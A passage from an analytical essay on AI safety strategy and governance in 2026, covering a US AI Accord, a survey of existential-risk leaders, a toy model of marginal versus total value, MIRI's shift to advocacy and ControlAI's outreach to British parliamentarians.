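Trump's November interview came five days after the midterm elections. Xiao Qian, who studies AI governance at Tsinghua University in Beijing, pointed to this timing and to Americans' opposition to data centres (凤凰网, *涉AI，特朗普最新表态*, 2026). Trump also said that he was willing to work with Democrats on safeguards, which would be natural after an election. But the Accord came five weeks before the vote, when he was dismissing fears that data centres would cost Republicans seats (Basu, *Trump, Big AI go all-in together*,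 2026). Public opinion therefore explains the interview better than it explains the Accord, unless he was more worried in September than he let on.

The companies' own part is just as hard to determine. Amodei, who had been calling for a slowdown, signed the Accord and described it as only "a start". Sacks credited Trump's leadership with getting the companies to accept responsibility. Both men had obvious reasons to describe the Accord as they did, and the companies may have signed mainly because they preferred voluntary promises to a law.

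None of these accounts identifies a conversation, memo or meeting that led Trump from the hoax post to the Accord. Bessent and Wiles wanted more oversight and got a little, but we would expect the same result if Mythos, the accidents and the election had caused the shift by themselves. Drafts of the Accord and records of who met Trump between 14 and 29 September would help distinguish between these explanations.

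Wiles's departure may provide some evidence too. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* calls Wiles the "undisputed AI wrangler" of the previous eight months, who coordinated the many departments involved. If the White House goes back to dismissing the danger without her and nothing else has changed, that would suggest she mattered a good deal. If its policy stays the same, either others also wanted that policy or she had persuaded them before she left.

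## Which kind of contribution do people in the field think counts most?

In February 2026, people about to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in work on existential risk, answered a survey about where extra money and staff should go. Fifty-nine of them let the organisers publish their answers. Each could pick up to three of 14 fields as most in need of significantly more resources. Advocacy, policy and governance, and corporate advocacy (presumably pressing AI companies to behave differently) led the list, and relations between China and the United States were also in the top group. Only 15% of the 58 people who answered this question chose technical safety research, which came tenth.

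The respondents were worried about AI, with a median estimate of 25% for the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Of the 59, 43 wanted more work on the risk of people using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent dictatorship. On average, the respondents slightly favored spending less on the older worry that AI systems will take over by themselves. The field still disagrees about which catastrophe it should try to prevent, so agenda-setting evidently isn't finished.

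Critics doubted that the survey represents the field. One said the invitations favoured a single cluster of views, which the critic guessed accounts for about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. The critic also pointed out that the organisers' reading list included popular memos urging more work on human takeover. An organiser replied that many people had probably answered before reading the memos. The memos also explain the answers about takeover better than they explain the enthusiasm about advocacy. Another critic thought only a few people at such a meeting are leaders, so averaging everyone's answers hides what those few believe. The question about kinds of risk was also ambiguous, because some respondents may have wanted work on every kind of risk to grow, while others may have been dividing a fixed budget.

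The organisers asked only about extra resources, so even a perfect sample wouldn't have shown how people rank past contributions. Someone who thinks technical research has done the most good could still choose advocacy if research already has plenty of money. One respondent said that the answers reflected which areas seemed most neglected.

### Total and marginal value

The total value of a kind of work is what it has achieved so far, and its marginal value is what one more unit of effort would add now. Suppose, with invented numbers, that avoiding a catastrophe requires decision-makers to pay attention, researchers to find a solution and companies to adopt it. If the chances of these are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.5, each assuming the earlier steps have happened, the chance of success is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.08. The middle column below shows how much that chance rises if one factor improves by 0.1. The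 last column swaps the starting values for attention and solution, which leaves the chance of success at 0.08 but reverses the ranking of the three improvements.

| Factor that improves by 0.1 | Gain if attention is 0.8 and solution 0.2 | Gain if attention is 0.2 and solution 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Solution | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Adoption | 0.016 | 0.016 |

Suppose that attention is at 0.8 only because advocates raised it from 0.1. Without them, the chance of success would be 0.01 instead of 0.08, so they account for seven of the eight percentage points. But improving attention further would now help less than improving either of the other two factors. A funder could therefore reasonably admire the advocates and still give the next grant to a researcher.

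Improvements of the same size may also differ in cost. If a million dollars would raise attention by 0.1 but the chance of a solution by only 0.02, spending it on attention would add 0.01 and spending it on research would add 0.008, so attention would be a slightly better use of the money.

Multiplying the factors assumes that success needs all of them. The result is different if there are two independent routes to safety and either is enough. For example, researchers might have a 50% chance of finding a method that companies adopt without being pushed, and governments a 10% chance of agreeing to halt development. The chance that at least one route works is then 1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 55%. Adding ten percentage points to the technical route raises this by nine points, and adding ten to the halt raises it by five. If safety needed both, the chance would be only 5%, and the same improvements would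 add one point and five points. The same improvement therefore helps most when made to the weakest factor if success needs all of them, but to the strongest route if one is enough.

### What the field thought in 2023

A few years ago, people in AI safety put more of their hope in technical work. *Big Picture AI Safety* interviewed 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked them to imagine that the AI safety community had prevented a catastrophe and to explain how. The experts talked most about technical solutions, a safety mindset among AI researchers, sensible regulation and a basic science of AI.

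The interviewer also asked about the movement's mistakes. Nine people complained of too much abstract theory and eight of insularity. Five thought it was probably bad that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind existed. Three said the movement had underestimated what it could achieve through the public and government. One of them, Jamie Bernardi, attributed this to a mistrust of governments and too little faith that people can solve coordination problems. Three others thought campaigning for a pause in AI development was a mistake.

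Not every subject came up in every interview, so these numbers are minimums. They also can't measure exactly how much opinion has changed since, because the Summit's organisers asked different people different questions. Nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, was available for an interview, and MIRI's views were already changing.

### MIRI turns to the public

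MIRI had spent most of two decades on technical research or on building a community that could do it. In December 2020 its head, Nate Soares, wrote that the research push it began in 2017 had "largely failed". Early in 2024, MIRI announced that policy and communication would probably take priority over research. Its main policy goal was an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. Failing that, it wanted governments to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project later.

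MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) attributes this shift to growing pessimism that anyone would solve alignment in time, and to relatively more hope for agreements between governments. MIRI became more hopeful because the public and politicians took the danger more seriously in 2023 than it had expected. At a Senate forum on AI, for instance, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, began by asking the guests for their probability of doom. MIRI still wrote that its policy efforts "seem very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan it knew of looked worse. This is an argument about marginal value, so it could be right even if the new strategy is very likely to fail.

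MIRI (2025) projected spending more on outreach in 2026 ($3.2 million) than on research ($2.3 million), a category that now includes most of its governance work. It still supports a small amount of alignment research. MIRI hoped that its December 2025 fundraiser would show how many donors supported its new focus. It raised about $3.4 million, including matching funds, against a target of $6 million. That suggests only moderate support, though it's hard to know what to expect from an organisation's first fundraiser in six years.

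One reader of the 2024 announcement predicted that MIRI would fail to influence politics but succeed in discouraging people from technical research. A MIRI staff member dissented in a footnote. This person thought research was what MIRI did best, and expected persuading decision-makers at AI companies to achieve more than regulation over the following one to three years. Nearly three years later, the doubts about regulation have proved fairly accurate, since the California and New York laws fall far short of the halt MIRI wants. But the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic now ask for limits on AI development themselves, and either public pressure or quiet persuasion could have caused this.

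Other advocates think MIRI's message is too narrow to build a movement. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a San Francisco protest against the AI race in March 2026, where Soares spoke and turnout was between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. In a 2025 poll, extinction had ranked last among the public's worries about AI. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First therefore wants to join forces with people angry about jobs, surveillance and data centres, arguing that AI safety alone will never match the industry's money. The commentator Anton Leicht objects that such a coalition might drop existential risk as soon as it had to compromise, and that the field could lose its credibility as a source of expertise if a campaign were badly run. Leicht's first worry seems reasonable, since a law that protects children from chatbots could satisfy most of the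 coalition without reducing the risk of extinction.

### ControlAI goes to the legislators

The nonprofit ControlAI approaches politicians directly. *The Direct Institutional Plan* sets out its approach in two steps. The first is to write policies aimed at superintelligence, such as bans on deliberately developing it and on precursors like automated AI research, and licences for advanced AI. The second is to tell every relevant person in the democratic process about the danger and ask them to take a public position.

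The plan rests on its originator's claim, in *The spectre haunting the AI safety community*, that most policymakers have never heard of extinction risk from AI, while think tanks act as if policymakers had heard the argument and needed careful persuading. Someone who briefs European officials similarly estimates that about 2% of the policymakers they deal with knew enough to have an opinion, another 10% had mostly heard the case dismissed, and the remaining 88% had never discussed it. If that's roughly right, holding more meetings matters more than refining the wording.

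ControlAI knew no British parliamentarians when it began contacting them in December 2024. By May 2026, with only about three staff working on the campaign, 125 parliamentarians had signed its statement, which says that superintelligent AI would compromise national security and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (lgonza, 2026) compared the campaign with eight others. ControlAI gained about 94 supporters a year, compared with 45 for Zero Hour, a similarly small group that campaigns for a climate and nature law. The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence in January 2026. In March, a group of MPs proposed an amendment that would let a minister shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency, but the House of Commons had not considered it by May.

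These numbers are impressive for three people, but the evaluators, lgonza and a co-author, belong to a group that works with ControlAI, as they disclose. About half of the politicians who were not already supporters signed after a briefing. That rate may fall as the campaign reaches the rest, because politicians who accept a meeting are probably more open to the idea than those who ignore the email.

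The main objection is that signatures may not lead to laws. A commenter on *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* was unimpressed by the two debates, because the Lords has little power and debates five to ten subjects every working day. Friends of the Earth's 2005 climate campaign, one of the eight in the comparison, asked MPs for much less but ended in the Climate Change Act. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* sorts policymakers into four levels: aware that serious people see a big problem, convinced of the problem themselves, actively pushing for safety, and pushing for it even when that requires some personal sacrifice. Someone who signs has probably reached the second level, but passing laws that companies oppose usually takes a few people at the fourth.

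Another question is whom to brief. Backbenchers can embarrass a minister, but the minister's department usually writes the bill. Of the 350 AI-related ministerial meetings that lgonza counted at the British department responsible for technology between late 2024 and late 2025, 314 were with industry and none were with ControlAI.

### The case for technical work

Defenders of technical work can argue that the advocates' own plans depend on it. A government that wants to require safe models needs a test that tells safe models from dangerous ones, and a treaty that limits AI training needs a way to detect secret training. MIRI's governance researchers now study how to monitor chips, which is effectively technical analysis. The dissenting staff member wanted more of this kind of work, including safety standards that regulators could use, and thought that well-founded technical arguments were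 what scientific advisers and companies most lacked.

Research has also become easier. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, one of the 17 experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety*, defended MIRI's early theoretical work by arguing that researchers then had no capable general models to experiment on. Now that much better models were available, Hubinger thought the best work was all empirical. A new researcher can therefore add more, even though there are far more researchers than before.

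Nora Belrose, another of the experts, argued that a pause would hurt research. Researchers would have to test their ideas on weak models, some development would move to places with looser rules, and progress might be more sudden once the pause ended. MIRI would answer that research that requires experimenting on ever more dangerous models isn't worth the risk.

People in the field worry most that technical safety work may advance AI capabilities. A former OpenAI researcher argued in 2026 that the alignment community had set out to advance safety faster than capabilities and had done the opposite, partly through its contributions to ChatGPT (the dispute about RLHF is one part of this). This critic trusts only research that aims at a deep scientific understanding of intelligence, and thinks most alignment research has given up that aim. Others replied that capabilities were the easier problem,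 and that no available strategy would clearly have advanced safety more relative to capabilities.

A newer question is how much human researchers will matter. In memos at the Summit, some people treated having AI systems do alignment research as a workable strategy, while others asked how this differs from building a superintelligence and hoping for the best. If the strategy works, the most useful thing people can do now may be to find ways to check research they couldn't have done themselves.

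### The case for working inside

People who favour working inside AI companies or governments think that a few well-placed people who understand the danger could matter more than thousands of signatures. A company can adopt a safety measure quickly, without waiting for a legislature. Christiano's decision to join the OpenAI Foundation's board fits this view, as did the hopes of MIRI's dissenter. Leicht makes a related case about government, where the field's credibility as a source of expert advice gives it access that a protest movement might lose.

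In an interview for *Big Picture AI Safety*, the researcher Daniel Filan contrasted this "inside game" with the environmental movement, which mostly protests against oil companies from outside. Filan found it hard to say which works better, but thought something might have gone wrong if people deeply worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies.

Critics mostly doubt that insiders stay independent. Three interviewees thought the movement was too close to the companies. Employees have a financial interest in their company's success, and some have signed contracts that impose lifelong limits on what they can say about it. Richard Ngo added that outsiders can't easily distinguish people who seek influence to prevent a catastrophe from people who just want power, since both raise money, keep secrets and look for important jobs. Insiders who believe these concerns don't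 apply to them may be right, but the public has no way to check.

### Where the disagreements come from

Much of this disagreement comes from different forecasts, including forecasts of how soon powerful AI will arrive. Summit respondents who expected an even chance of AGI by 2032 leaned towards devoting more resources to preventing takeover by misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards devoting fewer. But the correlation between respondents' dates and their estimates of existential risk was only −0.25, so differences in timing account for only about 6% of the variation in risk estimates.

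A short deadline also counts against any slow project, so it doesn't by itself favour one kind of work. MIRI concluded that alignment research would take too long, while its dissenting staff member concluded that regulation would. They could agree on when dangerous AI will arrive and still disagree about which project could finish before then.

People also disagree about how hard alignment is. If it's easy, companies will probably manage it without much outside help, because they want products that follow instructions. If it's nearly impossible, more researchers won't solve it either. Technical work therefore adds most if alignment is hard but achievable. Yudkowsky and Soares are very pessimistic. According to MIRI, both think humanity shouldn't attempt alignment at its present level of intelligence, and should first find ways to make people smarter. For them, a halt is the only sensible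 goal. At the Summit, some people thought alignment might be solvable and that developers had already substantially reduced the worrying behaviour of recent models. Others thought today's models are misaligned in ways that would threaten human survival if the models were more capable.

ControlAI cares most about whether governments can act in time. Its plan, described in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026), needs a critical mass of countries to take superintelligence at least as seriously as nuclear war. Transformer considers a treaty fairly unattainable, given the companies' money and the damage the Trump administration has done to American influence abroad, and expects more from customers, workers, investors and voters. A law in one country can backfire if it slows careful developers and leaves reckless ones elsewhere in the lead.

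Some people who doubt that governments will act soon still favour policy work, because they expect an accident to change politicians' minds. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a serious but survivable AI disaster, and that preparation would raise the chance of a good law afterwards from 20% to 40%. The preparation adds 0.3 × 0.2, or six percentage points, to the chance of a good law, even if it achieves nothing until the disaster happens. These numbers are invented too, but the example shows why somebody might spend years drafting bills that no legislature is ready to pass.

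People who otherwise agree differ in how much they trust the companies. Those who trust them will want to give them better methods and staff, while those who expect them to use only the methods that help sales will prefer outside pressure. Few people at the Summit seem to have trusted voluntary promises alone. There was broad agreement in its memos that safety commitments need independent oversight, which would help explain why policy and corporate advocacy did so well in the survey.

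Some of the disagreement may come from what work people enjoy rather than from their forecasts. Holly Elmore, who founded the American branch of the protest group PauseAI, told the interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* that researchers had talked themselves into believing that the work they enjoyed was the best way to save the world. The same could be true of campaigners who enjoy campaigning and insiders with interesting jobs. A survey that recorded respondents' jobs, and whether they changed their minds before or after changing jobs, would help test this.

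Ngo thinks the comparison is partly misconceived. In the same interviews, he called impact "a little meaningless" when people talk about individuals in isolation, because it is really a movement or a civilisation that has the impact, and each person's role is to help it work well. That is a fair warning to people who pursue clever private schemes to save the world, but a researcher with two job offers still has to work out which would do more good.
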